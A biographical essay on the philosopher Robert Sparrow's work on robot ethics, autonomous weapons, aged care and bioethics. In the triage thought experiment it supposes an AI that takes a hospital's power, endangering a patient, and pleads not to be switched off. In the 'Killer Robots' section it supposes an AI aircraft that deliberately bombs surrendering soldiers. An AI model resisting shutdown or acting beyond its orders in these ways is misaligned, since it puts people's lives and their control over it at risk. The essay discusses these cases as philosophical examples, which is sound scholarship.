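# Robert Sparrow, philosopher of technology, war and robotics at Monash University

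## From political philosophy to the ethics of robots, up to 2006

Robert Sparrow is an Australian philosopher who writes on the ethics of new technologies, including military robots, genetic selection and artificial intelligence. He is a professor in the Philosophy Program at Monash University in Melbourne. He is also an associate investigator at ADM+S, a national research centre on automated decision-making, according to the centre's *Robert Sparrow*. His best-known paper, "Killer Robots" (2007), argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for some killings by autonomous weapons.

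Most of this work belongs to applied ethics, the part of philosophy that examines practical questions, such as whether to use a technology or medical procedure. Sparrow came to it from political philosophy.

### Training and first posts

Sparrow took an honours degree in arts at the University of Melbourne and a doctorate at the Australian National University (ANU). His biographical page, *Professor Robert Sparrow*, gives no year for either degree, and ANU's repository record of his thesis has no date. He did his doctorate with the political philosopher Robert Goodin, on the liberal-communitarian debate over whether justice rests on principles any rational individual could accept or on the commitments of the communities that shape people.

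In *Respect for difference*, Sparrow began by dividing this debate into two questions. The first, about institutions, is which laws and rights a society should have. The second, about foundations, is what a case for any such law can finally appeal to. These questions are separate, so Sparrow could argue that claims about justice always start from somebody's particular commitments and still oppose letting a dominant community write its values into law.

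He turned next to identity. Communitarians had mostly written about ethnic and national communities. Sparrow also drew on feminist writers, and argued that membership of many overlapping social groups shapes people's identities. A deaf trade unionist, for example, belongs to two groups, and either may be the source of her deepest commitments. He thought liberals had underrated how far a person's culture determines which liberties she has reason to want. If the worth of a liberty depends on particular commitments, then no list of liberties is neutral between ways of life, and a liberal order is at best a practical way for people who disagree about the good to live together.

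That conclusion invites a charge of relativism, because if no impartial reasons bind every rational person, there seems to be no reason to argue with anyone outside one's own group. Sparrow's answer was respect, which he described as a "dialogical attitude of sensitivity towards the specificity of the other". Someone with this attitude has a reason to keep talking through a disagreement, even without an impartial reason to do so. He treated respect as a relation between social groups and held that its demands become clear only in a particular encounter. The thesis ends with a sketch of a society that has many public spheres, where people can express different sides of their identity. A critic will object that a group that feels no respect has, on this account, no further reason to start listening, whereas a liberal can at least call such a group unreasonable.

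Sparrow also developed and taught a course in media ethics at the University of Wollongong, in New South Wales, but he gives no dates for it. The title pages of his papers show his later affiliations. *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002) lists the Centre for Applied Philosophy and Public Ethics at the University of Melbourne. *The Turing Triage Test* (2004) lists Monash's School of Philosophy and Bioethics first and the Melbourne centre second, and he still listed both in 2006. Monash University's published profile of him does not give the year he arrived, but the papers place it between 2002 and 2005, since the 2004 issue carries a 2005 copyright line.

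Sparrow wrote on other subjects before he turned to robots. The earliest papers on his *Publications* page are "The ethics of terraforming" (1999), on making other planets habitable, "History and collective responsibility" (2000), and a paper with Goodin on the competition of ideas (2001). He also remained interested in anarchism and later wrote the closing pages, on the years since 1992, of the philosopher Richard Sylvan's reference article on the subject.

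### How he came to robots

Sparrow was interested in war before he was interested in machines. In a 2010 interview, *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, he dated his interest in military ethics to age 17, when he began studying philosophy. Australian governments tended to follow the United States into wars even though Australia usually faced no direct threat, and he wanted a way to judge those wars. He found it in just war theory, the tradition of argument about when war is justified and how it may be fought. Its rules on conduct in war, known as *jus in bello*, require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians and forbid attacks whose harms outweigh the military advantage.

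Sparrow first used robots as examples in his work. He told the same interviewer that he first wrote about AI to try out some arguments in moral psychology, and about robot pets to explore virtue ethics, which judges conduct by what it shows about, and does to, a person's character. In Ethics & International Affairs' *Interview with Robert Sparrow on Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect in Warfare* (2016), he illustrated the point with somebody who kicks a robot dog. The dog feels nothing, so if the kick still seems wrong, the fault must lie in the person kicking, and a philosopher can study that fault without the distraction of an animal's pain.

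Sparrow also took up the subject because he noticed how often the media proposed robots as companions for lonely older people, according to a footnote in *In the hands of machines?* (2006), which he wrote with the aged care consultant Linda Sparrow. While reading for the robot pets paper, he discovered that the military paid for most advanced robotics research, and he came across a promotional article about a guided weapon, titled "This bomb can think before it acts". He wondered in what sense that could be true, and the question led him to write "Killer Robots".

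### Could a machine be a person?

Sparrow presented an early version of the triage test at a conference in Lancaster, England, in December 2001. The test is meant to show whether a machine has acquired the moral standing of a human adult. The mathematician Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that a machine counts as intelligent if it can pass for a human being in a typed conversation. Sparrow adapted this idea by putting the machine in a person's place in a moral dilemma instead of a conversation.

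Sparrow asks the reader to imagine being the senior medical officer of a hospital that uses an AI to help with diagnosis. The AI reasons for itself and can pass the Turing test. Two patients are on life support when a fire destroys the hospital's transformer. The damaged back-up system will soon be able to sustain only one of them, and both will die if the officer doesn't choose. The officer chooses, and one patient dies. Later the AI's emergency battery begins to fail. The AI draws on the hospital's remaining power, which endangers the surviving patient, and pleads to go on existing. Switching it off would fuse its circuit boards and destroy it permanently. Sparrow stipulates that no other lives depend on the decision. A machine passes Sparrow's test when the choice between it and the patient has the same character as the choice between the two patients, so that it would sometimes be reasonable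 to save the machine and let the patient die.

Philosophers such as Peter Singer and Michael Tooley hold that a being is a person if it has certain capacities (self-awareness, reasoning, projects that extend over time), whatever its species. On this influential view, machines would pass the test sooner or later. Engineers who could build a machine with these capacities could presumably expand them. The machine might remember more than any human being, plan further ahead and, if pain and pleasure are only internal states with a certain function, suffer and enjoy more as well. The choice between the machine and a human patient would be a real dilemma only for a short period, after which the medical officer would always have to save the machine. Sparrow found this so implausible that he counted it against the theory of persons that led to it.

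He replaced it with an account taken mainly from the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, who was building on Ludwig Wittgenstein and Peter Winch. On this account, a person is the kind of being towards whom remorse, grief and sympathy make sense. The first choice in the hospital is a dilemma partly because the officer might dream of the dead patient's face for years, and we would understand if she did. Sparrow thought we could not take seriously anyone who claimed to feel the same about the machine.

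To explain why, he described a machine that looks like a filing cabinet with lights on the front. An engineer explains which pattern of flashes means pain and which means happiness, and people adjust how they treat it. Then she comes back flustered because she had consulted the wrong manual. People can now doubt whether she is right this time and whether the machine is only pretending, and no study of its behaviour or structure can remove that doubt. The doubt does not arise with human beings. When a man burns his hand, we see his pain in his face and in the way he moves, rather than inferring it.

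Sparrow said that this argument applied even to an android with a perfect human face. Anyone who learned that it was an artefact would have to ask what its makers had designed it to do, and the doubt would return. This is the most disputable step in the paper. In his article on robot dogs, he had defended the minds of animals by pointing out that a sceptic could doubt human minds on the same grounds, and a defender of androids can make the same reply. The step also relies on where a being came from, whereas Sparrow's abstract emphasises the body and implies that machines will fail the test only until their bodies and faces are as expressive as ours. In a footnote, he allowed that an AI made of organic material, or one that controlled an organic body, might pass, depending partly on whether people saw it as an individual with a history or as a manufactured unit that its owner could replace.

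Sparrow returned to the test in a later chapter, "Can machines be people?", where he gave a practical reason for wanting such a test: without one, researchers might unknowingly kill the first intelligent beings they create.

### Affection for a machine

If a machine has no inner life, it cannot return a person's love. By 2002, Sony had already sold some 90,000 of its robot dog AIBO, which it promoted as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". AIBO could signal six "emotions", and the latest version could respond to as many as 50 spoken commands. At least 13 other kinds of robot pet were on sale, and several researchers had proposed using such machines to comfort isolated older people.

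Sparrow accepted much of the case for robot pets. Contact with real animals lowers blood pressure and eases loneliness, and he expected that a robot with fur and a warm body might one day produce the same feelings. But he denied that those feelings would be worth as much, because people can share an experience only with a companion who is also having it. Kindness likewise requires an object that can be better or worse off, so nobody can be kind to a rock. Sparrow also counted the convenience of robots against them. Much of what ties people to their pets comes from the demands the animals make, so a robot dog that its owner can put on standby before a holiday lacks part of what makes a real dog matter.

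Sparrow argued that this should trouble even someone who is happy with her robot, because the value of love or grief depends on what it is directed at. In his view, the feelings that suit a robot are those that suit a car or a wristwatch. An owner who loves the machine as she would a dog must believe at some level that it loves her back. By holding this false belief, she fails in what Sparrow called a weak duty to herself to see the world as it is. He described the result as sentimentality "of a morally deplorable sort".

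He judged the owners less harshly than that phrase suggests, conceding that "unethical" might be too dramatic a word for what was really foolishness. He mainly criticized those who design and sell robots to create the illusion, or who can foresee that their robots will create it. He compared them to a family that connects its grandparents to a virtual reality machine. The grandparents enjoy parties and downhill skiing while lying in a drab nursing home room, and few people would find this acceptable even if the grandparents agreed. He considered a robot dog given as a toy no worse than a television. He also said that his argument would no longer apply if somebody built a robot with a real personality.

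The philosopher Russell Blackford replied to Sparrow in *Robots and reality* (2012). Blackford agreed that a disposition to seek the truth is a virtue but thought it must leave room for small, familiar indulgences, including affection for a robot pet. This is a strong reply to the claim that we have a duty to see the world accurately, because Sparrow had made that duty so weak, but it is less effective as a defence of a manufacturer who profits from an old man's mistake.

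### Robots in aged care

By 2006 the argument had shifted towards economics. Sparrow and Sparrow reviewed the jobs that roboticists had proposed for robots in aged care and found most of them unpromising. A robot strong enough to lift frail people is also heavy enough to crush them, and hospitals already had mechanical hoists. Alarm pendants and cameras did much of what a robot monitor would do. Cleaning was more plausible because it involves limited movements in regular surroundings.

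But cleaning was also where they saw the most harm. In many institutions, cleaners provide much of the residents' human contact, and Australians who lived alone in old age spent over 79% of their waking time by themselves. Studies had linked isolation to depression and earlier death. The Sparrows thought it naive to hope, as roboticists did, that machines would take over the chores and leave staff free to talk. Staff accounted for 75 to 80% of operating costs in Australian high-care facilities, so they expected managers to use robots to employ fewer people.

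They also made a point about autonomy that recalls the thesis on respect. A cleaner who moves a chair because a resident asks her to is another person giving weight to the resident's wishes. The resident gets no such recognition from a robot that moves the chair.

The argument about deception returned, now with an emphasis on what people want. Failing to see the world accurately was only a "minor" moral failure. Most of us want friends, and would not settle for merely believing we have them. A robot that makes someone feel loved therefore leaves her desire unmet, however content she is, and whoever gives it to her for that purpose is manipulating her. This version is better than the one from 2002 because it is based on the older person's own interests and does not require disapproving of her feelings.

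The Sparrows accepted that robots might help staff turn bedridden patients or carry trays, provided that nobody cut staff hours as a result. For other uses, they proposed a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of older people would meet at length, question roboticists and their critics, and then vote. The options would have to include better human care, not just robots or nothing. They predicted that such a poll would reject most of the proposed roles for robots. They admitted that residents in one trial had liked the robot they were given, but suspected that the enthusiasm would fade once researchers stopped asking for opinions.

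The roboticist Tony Prescott, in *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care*, objected that this was a slippery slope argument and that the Sparrows had not shown the slide was likely. He wrote that critics who describe a worst case should also consider what could prevent it. This is a fair objection to the economic argument. The Sparrows had identified a motive for replacing staff, but their figures came from a sector that hardly used robots, and a law on minimum staffing, for instance, might block the outcome they feared. The objection does not apply to their argument about deception, which would apply even to one robot sold as a friend to one resident.

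The aged care paper has drawn the most attention of the three, with 132 citations on the repository PhilArchive, against 40 for the triage test paper and 39 for the robot dogs paper. When Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots in aged care* (2016), he granted that progress might prove any particular pessimistic estimate of robots' abilities wrong. He now based his argument more on respect and recognition, which he thought robots could not provide however capable they became.

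## Killer robots and the debate over autonomous weapons, 2007 to 2016

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow combined his interest in just war theory with his doubts about whether a machine could be a person. He had started the research by 2002. That April he received an email from the US Army colonel who managed Future Combat Systems, a programme to build what journalists called a "robot army". Sparrow's notes cite military web pages that he read in August.

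The paper is about autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. Sparrow described several that armed forces already had or were developing, including a US Air Force munition meant to search 33 square miles, identify a target and choose among three warhead configurations. He thought that weapons which merely pursue a target on their own raised the same ethical questions as other long-range weapons. His argument concerned later machines that would really make their own decisions. Such a machine would act on something like beliefs, desires and values, and would revise them as it learned from experience, so nobody could fully predict what it would do. Sparrow took no position on how autonomous a weapon could be in this sense, and in 2010 he said that no military robot of the time came close.

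### The argument of "Killer Robots"

Sparrow began with the requirement that someone must be morally and legally answerable for each death in war. He considered this part of *jus in bello*, or a precondition for applying it. Killing an enemy when nobody will answer for the decision treats him "like vermin". His family is entitled to know who killed him and why, and courts cannot punish war crimes if they cannot identify the criminals. Sparrow accepted that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame. The requirement therefore rules out a weapon only if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.

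He then imagined an aircraft, controlled by an artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and want to surrender. The machine does this deliberately, not because it has malfunctioned or misread its orders. Its reasons might be that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or that the bombing will frighten other soldiers. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considered whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine could be blamed.

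The programmers would be at fault if they had been negligent, but they may not have been. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle accepts that risk. More importantly, a machine that learns can make choices that its programmers neither foresaw nor encouraged. Sparrow compared blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

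Armed forces prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow found this reasonable if "autonomous" only meant "unpredictable". But people value smart weapons because they hit the right targets more reliably than ordinary ones, so their autonomy must involve more than unpredictability. If the machine really chooses its targets, the officer's orders influence but do not determine what it does, and it is unfair to punish her for its choice.

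Sparrow then considered whether the machine itself could be held responsible. He argued that we can hold someone responsible only if we can at least imagine punishing them, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move us to sympathy, or to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow had used the same standard in his triage test, and he doubted that any machine would meet it. If one did, it would be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of a soldier would bring no moral gain.

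A machine could thus act too independently for anyone else to be responsible for what it does, yet be unable to bear responsibility itself. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, and credited discussions with the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale for showing him the merits of the comparison. No commander fully controls the decisions of a child with a gun, but the child understands too little of their moral meaning to deserve punishment. Using child soldiers is therefore wrong partly because nobody is responsible for the deaths of the people they kill, though this is not the main reason.

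An army could always fill this gap in responsibility by ruling that the officer who sent the robot into action is to blame. Sparrow therefore concluded that using autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. In a footnote, Sparrow called this an oversimplification, since other people can share responsibility by helping the agent or by creating the circumstances in which it acts. This is a large concession, because an officer who sends an armed machine into battle creates such circumstances.

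### Why he doubted that humans would stay in control

An obvious solution is to require a person to approve every attack. The colonel had quickly assured Sparrow that the army would do this. Sparrow agreed that it would avoid the problem in the short to medium term, but he did not expect the requirement to last. Air combat was becoming too fast for human reactions, and an enemy could jam or destroy the communication links that remote control requires. Once one country had weapons that did not wait for approval, its rivals would have a strong reason to build them too.

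He added that a person with the final say might still depend on a machine's judgement. Researchers were working on cockpit displays in which a computer would interpret radar data and mark each object as friend or foe. If the computer was wrong and the pilot fired, it would be unclear whether the pilot was to blame.

By 2010 Sparrow was blunter, calling the military's promise to keep a human "in the loop" a "politically expedient fiction" and saying that the better military analysts knew it. He thought governments could keep the promise if they made a concerted effort, but they would have to give up some uses of robots, such as long-range anti-submarine warfare.

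### Can someone accept the blame?

In the same interview, Sparrow said that armies that used these weapons anyway should impose strict liability, so that whoever ordered the use of a robot would answer for any deaths it caused. He admitted that this might punish officers for things they could not reasonably have foreseen or prevented, but he worried that otherwise nobody would be held responsible. He thus accepted that the gap in responsibility could be closed, though with the drawback he had identified in 2007.

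Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, tried to close the gap Sparrow had described. They agreed with him that someone must be responsible, and that this could be neither the programmer nor an unfeeling machine. But they thought he had overlooked consent. A president or general could sign a "blank check", accepting in advance the blame or praise for whatever the robots did, as a condition of holding high office. A ship's captain already takes the blame for acts by her officers that she did not cause. If no one was willing to sign, the army should not use the robots. Champagne and Tonkens did not endorse the weapons themselves.

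Their proposal answers the complaint about unfairness to the officer if she consents freely, which may be hard to ensure when her career depends on it. It does less for the people killed. Sparrow had said that their families were owed the reasons for the killing as well as the name of someone responsible. An officer who signed a form months earlier can explain why she let the robots fight, but not why one of them bombed these prisoners.

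Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looked instead to the chain of command, which divides responsibility among people at different levels and limits what each may decide. He argued that if robots worked within this hierarchy, their creators and their civilian and military superiors would be responsible for the robots' actions. Sparrow had already raised a problem for this view in 2010. When soldiers disobey orders and commit a crime that their commander took all feasible steps to prevent, the blame passes to the soldiers, but a robot cannot take on blame in the same way.

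Wood (2024) later replied more simply that in almost all cases, some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. Sparrow could answer that someone is responsible for deploying a robot but not for what it does in battle, since he had said that a person who conscripts children seems to be responsible for conscripting them rather than for what they do in battle. Wood's reply is convincing for any weapon whose likely errors a commander can estimate beforehand, which includes the weapons armies have been building, but it is less convincing for the machine Sparrow imagined.

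### Is the real question about risk?

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, attacked the comparison with child soldiers. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, had children abducted and armed, and Simpson and Müller had no doubt that he and his adult lieutenants were responsible for the killings those children committed. It is negligent to give a weapon to someone not competent to use it, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. This argument is persuasive about children but less so about a robot that usually obeys the laws of war better than soldiers do, since using such a robot might not be negligent.

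Simpson and Müller gave another answer for reliable robots. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because the money needed for a stronger bridge was better spent elsewhere. Regulators could likewise decide how reliably a robot must avoid killing civilians. If everyone had met that standard and the robot still killed a civilian, nobody would be to blame. On this view, the important question is whether the risk is fair to those who bear it.

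To explain what makes a risk fair, Simpson and Müller imagined a population of 20 million in which each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, which gives 40 expected deaths. Halving everyone's risk would reduce this to 20. Another policy would reduce it to 11 by cutting the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people while raising it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, but this endangers some people for the benefit of others. They argued that using killer robots could resemble a third policy, which removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. Everyone would gain, though unequally, because the country that sends robots would keep its soldiers safe and enemy civilians would be safer than if human soldiers came.

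They therefore required that robots endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technically feasible. They summed up their position as "Regulate; don't ban", but left open other objections, including that the weapons might make governments too willing to go to war.

Simpson and Müller gave the best of the replies, because they accepted that some deaths would be nobody's fault and asked when that is tolerable. But their reply does not fully answer Sparrow's example. He had stipulated that the aircraft bombed the prisoners deliberately, and a bridge does not collapse deliberately. Simpson and Müller themselves said that the responsibility gap they found tolerable arises at a lower level of autonomy than the one he described. In 2007 Sparrow had treated less autonomous weapons much like artillery, so the two sides disagreed less about those weapons than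 their conclusions suggest.

### From argument to arms control

By then, Sparrow's own work was moving towards weapons already in use. Sparrow, Wolfendale and the philosopher Tony Coady received $440,000 from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that awards competitive grants for university research. From 2007 to 2009 they studied how new technology might affect soldiers' characters, the ethical commitments of armed forces and the application of just war theory.

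Sparrow did not oppose all military robots. In 2010 he said that a commander should send a robot instead of a soldier whenever it could do the job without creating other ethical problems, and he saw nothing wrong with using robots to clear mines. He had counted at least 23 ethical issues raised by robotic weapons, and thought the most important was what the Yale scholar Paul Kahn called "riskless warfare". Traditionally, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers because the enemy threatens them. A Taliban fighter in Afghanistan is no threat to a drone operator in Nevada, so it is harder to explain why the fighter is a legitimate target when his unarmed supporters are not. Sparrow was not sure that this argument worked, because even in ordinary war soldiers may attack sleeping enemies.

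In *Predators or Plowshares?*, Sparrow (2009) argued for arms control on different grounds, namely that robotic weapons would make wars more likely. Governments that expect few casualties may go to war more readily. Robots might also wait for long periods just outside a rival's airspace or waters. If they could strike almost without warning, the rival would have little time to work out whether an attack had begun and might mobilize by mistake. An autonomous weapon's decision to fire could start a war that nobody wanted. Sparrow gave little weight to the popular complaint that distance makes killing easier, since countries already tolerated area bombing from B-52s.

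Sparrow proposed that states begin by limiting the range of armed robots and the length of their missions. If that proved impossible, states should agree not to deploy the robots within a certain distance of one another's territory in peacetime. At the least, they should limit the destructive power of the weapons that long-range robots carry. He also wanted a way to hold back autonomous weapons, although he thought the military pressure to build them was extremely strong. In 2010 he suggested starting with agreements between pairs of countries or within regions. He did not expect the United States or Israel, which led in the technology, to accept limits until their rivals posed a similar threat.

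He recognized that such a treaty would be hard to enforce. Two robots with the same engines, sensors and weapons can have very different abilities if their software differs, and engineers can develop that software in simulation, out of inspectors' sight. Research on robot soccer or search and rescue also has military uses, so a ban on research could cover much of what universities do. These problems are worst for limits on autonomy, because range and payload depend more on hardware, which inspectors could check more easily.

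Sparrow ended the 2009 article by challenging other critics to ask for arms control rather than just more debate. He became a founding member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which seeks limits on military robots. He also co-chaired the technical committee on robot ethics at the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, as Ethics & International Affairs noted in 2016. In 2012 he called on engineers to refuse to work on military robotics, which they could do without a treaty.

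Sparrow's responsibility argument also reached campaigners. Simpson and Müller observed that versions of it were usually the central moral case in the policy debate, and that Human Rights Watch had credited it in a 2012 report against killer robots. Non-governmental organizations then began campaigning for a treaty to ban the weapons.

### Robots and respect

As the campaign grew, Sparrow became less sure that the responsibility argument could support it. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he conceded that the argument probably required a richer kind of autonomy than the weapons then in development would have. Some of them seemed likely to have no agency at all. He now counted a weapon as autonomous if it could identify and choose targets without human oversight and was so complex that people could not be certain whom it would attack or why, even when it worked perfectly.

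He also conceded some points to Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who argued that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers. Sparrow did not think robots could do so in cities, and he rejected Arkin's plan to build ethics into them. But he accepted that in some settings robots might distinguish military from civilian targets more reliably than people do. Few civilians are present in submarine warfare or air combat, and tanks have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. Robots would still have trouble recognizing an enemy who could no longer fight, such as a badly wounded soldier, who might look like one lying in ambush.

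Arkin thought robots only had to do better than soldiers. Sparrow replied that an army cannot excuse killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that others kill three. He argued that we can demand perfect compliance from soldiers, even if they seldom achieve it, because they are free to comply. In his view, Arkin's comparison worked only if nothing mattered except the number of civilian deaths. That objection does not apply to Simpson and Müller, who argued that each civilian would be safer. Sparrow's point about consent answers them better. Civilians who prefer robots to frightened soldiers are choosing between two threats to their lives, and a preference formed in that position justifies neither threat.

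His main argument drew on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person and direct what we do at him "as a subject". If the robot decides whom to kill, nobody stands in this relation to the victim. Sparrow thought this explained much of the public's unease, but he noticed that the argument treats the robot as the killer. One could equally regard the robot as a tool of the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile rarely knows whom it will kill, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If people can use those weapons and still respect the enemy, it seems they can do so with robots.

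Sparrow replied that the officer does stand in a relation to the people she kills, but a disrespectful one. What counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of what it expresses about the dead person's humanity. He argued that most people feel sending a robot to kill someone expresses a similar contempt, and he cited a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea. He concluded that a treaty could justifiably class autonomous weapons as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, as treaties had done with poison gas. He admitted that relying on convention made the case "much weaker than critics might prefer".

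Conventions also change, and Simpson and Müller had predicted that people would get used to robots, as they had to artillery, and stop regarding death by robot as an insult. Sparrow accepted that his argument would fail if this happened, though he suspected that familiarity might instead strengthen the outrage. He told Ethics & International Affairs that the possibility that attitudes might soften was a reason to act soon, while the public still found the weapons repugnant.

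The philosophers Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply also titled *Robots and Respect*, argued that there was no real difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones, and so no moral difference. They added that if sending soldiers would be permissible but sending robots would kill fewer civilians, then sending the robots is compatible with respect. In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow criticized the usual ways of explaining why some weapons are evil in themselves. He noted that even an anti-personnel mine can be used discriminately, in a marked and fenced field, and that accepted weapons can also cause terrible suffering.

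The comparison with other weapons weakens Sparrow's case only a little, because he had already made it himself and had based his argument on how people regard robots. The point about civilians is harder to answer, because his argument is mainly about disrespect for enemy combatants, and it is not clear why sparing them an insult should outweigh the lives of bystanders. He had told his interviewer that saving lives does not justify every means, and that nobody should firebomb a kindergarten to shorten a war. But that would be wrong whatever people's conventions were, whereas on his own account sending a robot is wrong only while people see it as disrespectful.

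## Bioethics, research grants and promotion to professor

While the debate over killer robots grew, Sparrow published mostly on bioethics, the subject of 24 of the 27 refereed articles he lists for 2010 to 2015. The other three are on war. Xavier Symons, who interviewed him for the bioethics news site BioEdge in *Diversity, disability and eugenics*, wrote that Sparrow was "arguably best known for his work in bioethics" and repeated Richard Sharp's description of him as an "intellectual gadfly".

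Much of this work is about human enhancement, the use of genetic or other technology to improve capacities beyond what health requires. Sparrow said that his liberal intuitions made him suspicious of state regulation in this area, while his communitarian leanings made him worry that enhancement would change what it means to be human. He had already set these two outlooks against each other in his doctorate, and did so again in his writing on deafness.

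### Deaf culture and the cochlear implant

A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve directly and lets some deaf people hear. Surgeons fitted implants in children as young as two, because people who are deaf early in life find it very hard to learn to speak. During the 1980s and early 1990s many deaf people protested, and some compared the search for a cure to genocide. They called themselves Deaf, with a capital letter, and saw themselves as members of a minority culture with its own language, schools and clubs.

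In *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005), Sparrow defended this view of deafness, arguing that many of the disadvantages deaf people face come from how society is organized and would shrink if, for example, everyone learned to sign. He also doubted that an appeal to the "normal" body could show that deaf people are disabled. Men and women have different bodily capacities and we count both as normal, so he asked why the normal range could not include deaf people too.

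He then compared two accounts of why culture matters. On the liberal account, which he took from Will Kymlicka, a culture gives people self-respect and a range of choices, so we can rank cultures by how many choices they offer. On the communitarian account, which comes mainly from Michael Sandel, people want valuable opportunities rather than just more of them, and their culture shapes what they find valuable. Sparrow had made the same point about liberties in his thesis.

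On both accounts, Sparrow had reason to object to the implants then available, because a child might hear too poorly to join the hearing world and, if her parents had discouraged signing, might never become fluent in any language. To separate the two accounts, he imagined a "bionic ear" that gave perfect hearing. A liberal would have to favour it, because the larger hearing world offers more options, and might even regard parents who refused it as abusive. A communitarian could accept that Deaf and hearing parents will each reasonably think their own culture offers a child more of value. Sparrow concluded that parents should decide for their own children.

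This would not save Deaf culture, because about 90% of deaf children have hearing parents. If most of those parents chose cochlear implants, Deaf communities would shrink until even Deaf parents thought their children would be better off elsewhere. Sparrow also argued that a multicultural state should avoid taking sides between its cultures, and that it shows disrespect for Deaf people if it funds research likely to destroy their culture. Hearing culture faces no such threat if nobody develops the implants. He thought this was a reason against public funding for implants designed for children who have not yet learned a spoken language, though other considerations might outweigh it.

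The philosopher Neil Levy had commented on the article before publication, but it did not persuade him. Levy (2007) argued in *Must Publicly Funded Research Be Culturally Neutral?* that parents have a stronger claim than a community to decide which culture a child joins. He also argued that children have a right to an open future, with a wide range of valuable choices, and that deaf people do badly on several social and economic measures. If parents' rights matter so much, he added, a government that refuses to fund the research denies hearing parents the means to bring their children into their own culture. He thought the end of Deaf culture would be sad but not tragic.

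Sparrow had already answered the point about funding by arguing that parents have a weaker claim to make the government develop a technology than to stop it from interfering with one that exists. This distinction is reasonable, but it leaves out the children. In weighing the interests for and against funding, Sparrow mainly set hearing parents' wishes against those of Deaf people, and said little about what the children who would use the device stood to gain. It is also doubtful that withholding money to protect a culture is neutral. His best defence was that a neutral state should give equal consideration to cultures as groups as well as to their members, but he admitted that such arguments are controversial.

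He returned to the subject in *Implants and ethnocide* (2010), using an example from the novelist Douglas Adams. A government gives every child of a linguistic minority a "Babel fish", which sits in the ear and translates the majority's language. The children gain opportunities, but within two generations few people speak the minority's language. Sparrow thought such a policy would show a profound lack of respect for the minority, even if no individual ended up worse off.

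He acknowledged that real implants work much less well than the fish, that deafness is arguably a medical condition as well as a cultural one, and that most deaf children have hearing parents. He thought these differences complicated the comparison but did not entirely defeat it. Citing Levy, he now suspected that the demands of hearing parents would become harder to resist as implants improved. So many parents were choosing implants that they had largely settled the controversy in practice. The next challenge was genetic testing. He expected parents to find that decision even easier, since choosing a hearing embryo carries no risk of leaving a child between two cultures.

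### Enhancement and the old eugenics

Preimplantation genetic diagnosis lets parents test IVF embryos and choose which to implant. They mostly use it to avoid serious disease. John Harris, at the University of Manchester, and Julian Savulescu, at Oxford, argued that parents should go further and have the best children they can. Harris and Savulescu were concerned with the welfare of individuals and left the decision to parents, whereas the eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve the race, by force if necessary.

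In *A Not-So-New Eugenics* (2011), Sparrow argued that these differences were smaller than they looked. He treated both men as consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. A child's welfare depends on her genes and her surroundings, including other people's prejudices. In a racist society, a child with the skin colour of the dominant group has better prospects. Sparrow argued that if parents must maximize their child's welfare, those in most of Europe, North America and Australia should choose tall white boys, probably with blond hair and blue eyes.

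Savulescu answered that we should respond to injustice by changing society instead of genes. Sparrow replied that this gives up some of the individual child's welfare for a social goal, which is what the new eugenics was supposed to avoid. He also pointed out that in any given environment one embryo will nearly always have better prospects than the rest. If a stranger's spare IVF embryo has the best genes available, everyone might have a strong reason to want a child genetically identical to it.

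Harris and Savulescu could oppose coercion partly because choosing one embryo over another usually harms nobody. A different choice would have produced a different child, so a child born with worse prospects could not have had better ones. Sparrow replied that the choice can still harm other people. For example, a genetic change might give strong but incomplete resistance to a dangerous infection. It would prevent epidemics only if enough children had it, so parents who refused it would endanger everyone else's children. If the change were cheap, a consequentialist might have to support a law requiring it.

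Sparrow admitted that he had not shown any particular form of coercion to be justified, and a consequentialist can point to the terrible results of past attempts. But his argument shows that for a consequentialist, parents' freedom depends on a calculation that might favor coercion in the future. Savulescu and his co-author Guy Kahane had denied in 2009 that the duty to have the best child rests on consequentialism. Sparrow was unconvinced, because he thought other moral theories rarely require people to maximize anything.

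He made a related argument about sex selection in several papers from 2010 onwards. Harris had said that we should judge whether someone is in a "harmed condition" by what could be better for them, without asking what is normal. Women live three to seven years longer than men, so on this view being born male looks like a harm, and parents should choose girls. In *Harris, harmed states and sexed bodies* (2011), Sparrow argued that we sometimes have to refer to what is normal for a person's sex. For example, doctors might be negligent if they failed to restore a young woman's womb, but nobody would call them negligent for failing to give a boy one.

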